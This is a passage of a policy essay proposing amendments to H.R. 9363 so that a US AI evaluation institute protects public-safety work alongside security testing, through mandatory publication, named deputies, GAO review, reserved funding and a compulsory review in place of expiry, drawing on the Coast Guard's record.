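A duty to publish would help show whether the institute was neglecting either purpose. The law could require a public summary of every evaluation within 90 days, and let the director withhold test questions, attack methods and unpatched flaws. A director who withheld a whole report would have to give the reasons to a congressional committee. The summaries would also show whether the institute was reporting on American models as readily as on Chinese ones.

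Having a named deputy for each purpose gives someone a professional reason to defend it. The deputy for public safety should have a say in choosing tests and the right to add a separate statement to the annual report, or they could end up isolated. A hostile minister could also leave the post empty or appoint someone who doesn't want to use its powers.

Outside review checks the institute's own account. For an AI institute, the reviewer would need staff hours by purpose, the kind of data the FBI could provide but the Coast Guard could not. The reviewer also needs some independence from the minister. American law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen without giving that notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. GAO may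 be a safer choice, since it works for Congress.

A director with a fixed term can refuse an improper request with less fear of losing the job, as the American institute's director did in April 2026. But the term gives little protection if a president can dismiss the director anyway, as is now the case at the consumer finance bureau. A law could still require written reasons for a dismissal. Of the six tools, this one does the least for public-safety work in particular, because a protected director may still care only about security.

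The tools depend on one another. Nobody can tell whether officials have respected a protected duty without records of hours, and staff may be unable to carry it out if no money is reserved for it. The Coast Guard had a protected duty and outside review but no fixed share for its older missions, and the share of hours it spent on them fell and stayed low.

### Changes that would protect public-safety work

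| Clause of H.R. 9363 | Now | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Activities, (a)(2) | Names national and economic security | Also name harm to people who use AI or are affected by its ordinary use |
| Director, (b) | No fixed term and no deputies | Set a term and name a deputy for each purpose |
| Duties, (c)(1) | Requires security evaluation, permits other tests | Require tests for harm in ordinary use, including harm to children |
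| Consultation, (c)(2) | Names security and intelligence agencies | Add the FTC and the health department |
| Covered systems, (c)(5) | Defined by security implications | Add systems that large numbers of people or many children use |
| Publication, (c)(6) | "May" publish | "Shall" publish a summary, with listed exceptions |
| Confidentiality, (e) | No government may use shared information to regulate | Exempt the center's own tests of products already on sale |
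| Annual report, (i) | Gives one total budget | Give money and staff hours for each purpose, for GAO to check |
| Money, (j) | $20 million with no division | Reserve a minimum for public-safety work |
| Expiry, (k) | Ends after five years | Review after four years, with no automatic end |

The changes to duties and funding matter most. If Congress changed only the list of activities, the institute would have a dual mandate on paper but could still spend everything on hacking tests. The confidentiality change is deliberately small. It keeps developers' secrets protected but makes clear that the FTC can use what the center learns by testing chatbots anyone can buy.

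Ending the automatic expiry is less clearly an improvement. A deadline forces Congress to reconsider the institute, and supporters of public-safety work could use the occasion to strengthen it. But the institute would lose its legal basis if Congress were too busy or divided to renew it. A compulsory review provides most of the benefit without that risk.

### Do fixed duties age badly?

Critics of detailed AI laws argue that the technology changes faster than Congress can amend them. In a statement supporting the FRONTIER Act, reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom warned that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". Freedman prefers independent verifiers who compete and are accountable for real-world results.

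The objection is strong against a law that lists specific tests. H.R. 9363's seven threats reflect what worried security engineers in 2026, and some may be minor by 2030. A law that required a set number of chatbot conversations would be just as likely to waste staff time once most people use agents instead. Reserved money can also keep a weak research programme running, because the institute has to spend it on something.

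The objection that new technology will make the law outdated is much weaker when the law lists purposes. People will still need protection from harmful products when today's chatbots are obsolete, just as sailors still needed rescue after the Coast Guard replaced its boats. Congress can set the purposes and the minimum share of resources in law and let the institute choose the tests. H.R. 9363 already works this way for security, since officials can update the definition of a covered system without a new law.

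The law should have a separate rule for emergencies. If a new model could break into most hospital networks, the institute should be able to move all its staff to that problem for a few weeks. Section 888 allows a 90-day waiver, which requires a written justification to Congress. An AI law could copy this waiver and add that only Congress can extend it.

The Coast Guard's record gives little reason to fear that a protected duty would make an institute too rigid. Its 11 missions have not changed in law since 2002, yet it multiplied its port patrols within two years and later kept extra resources on migration for more than three years. The ban was too weak to protect the Coast Guard's other missions.
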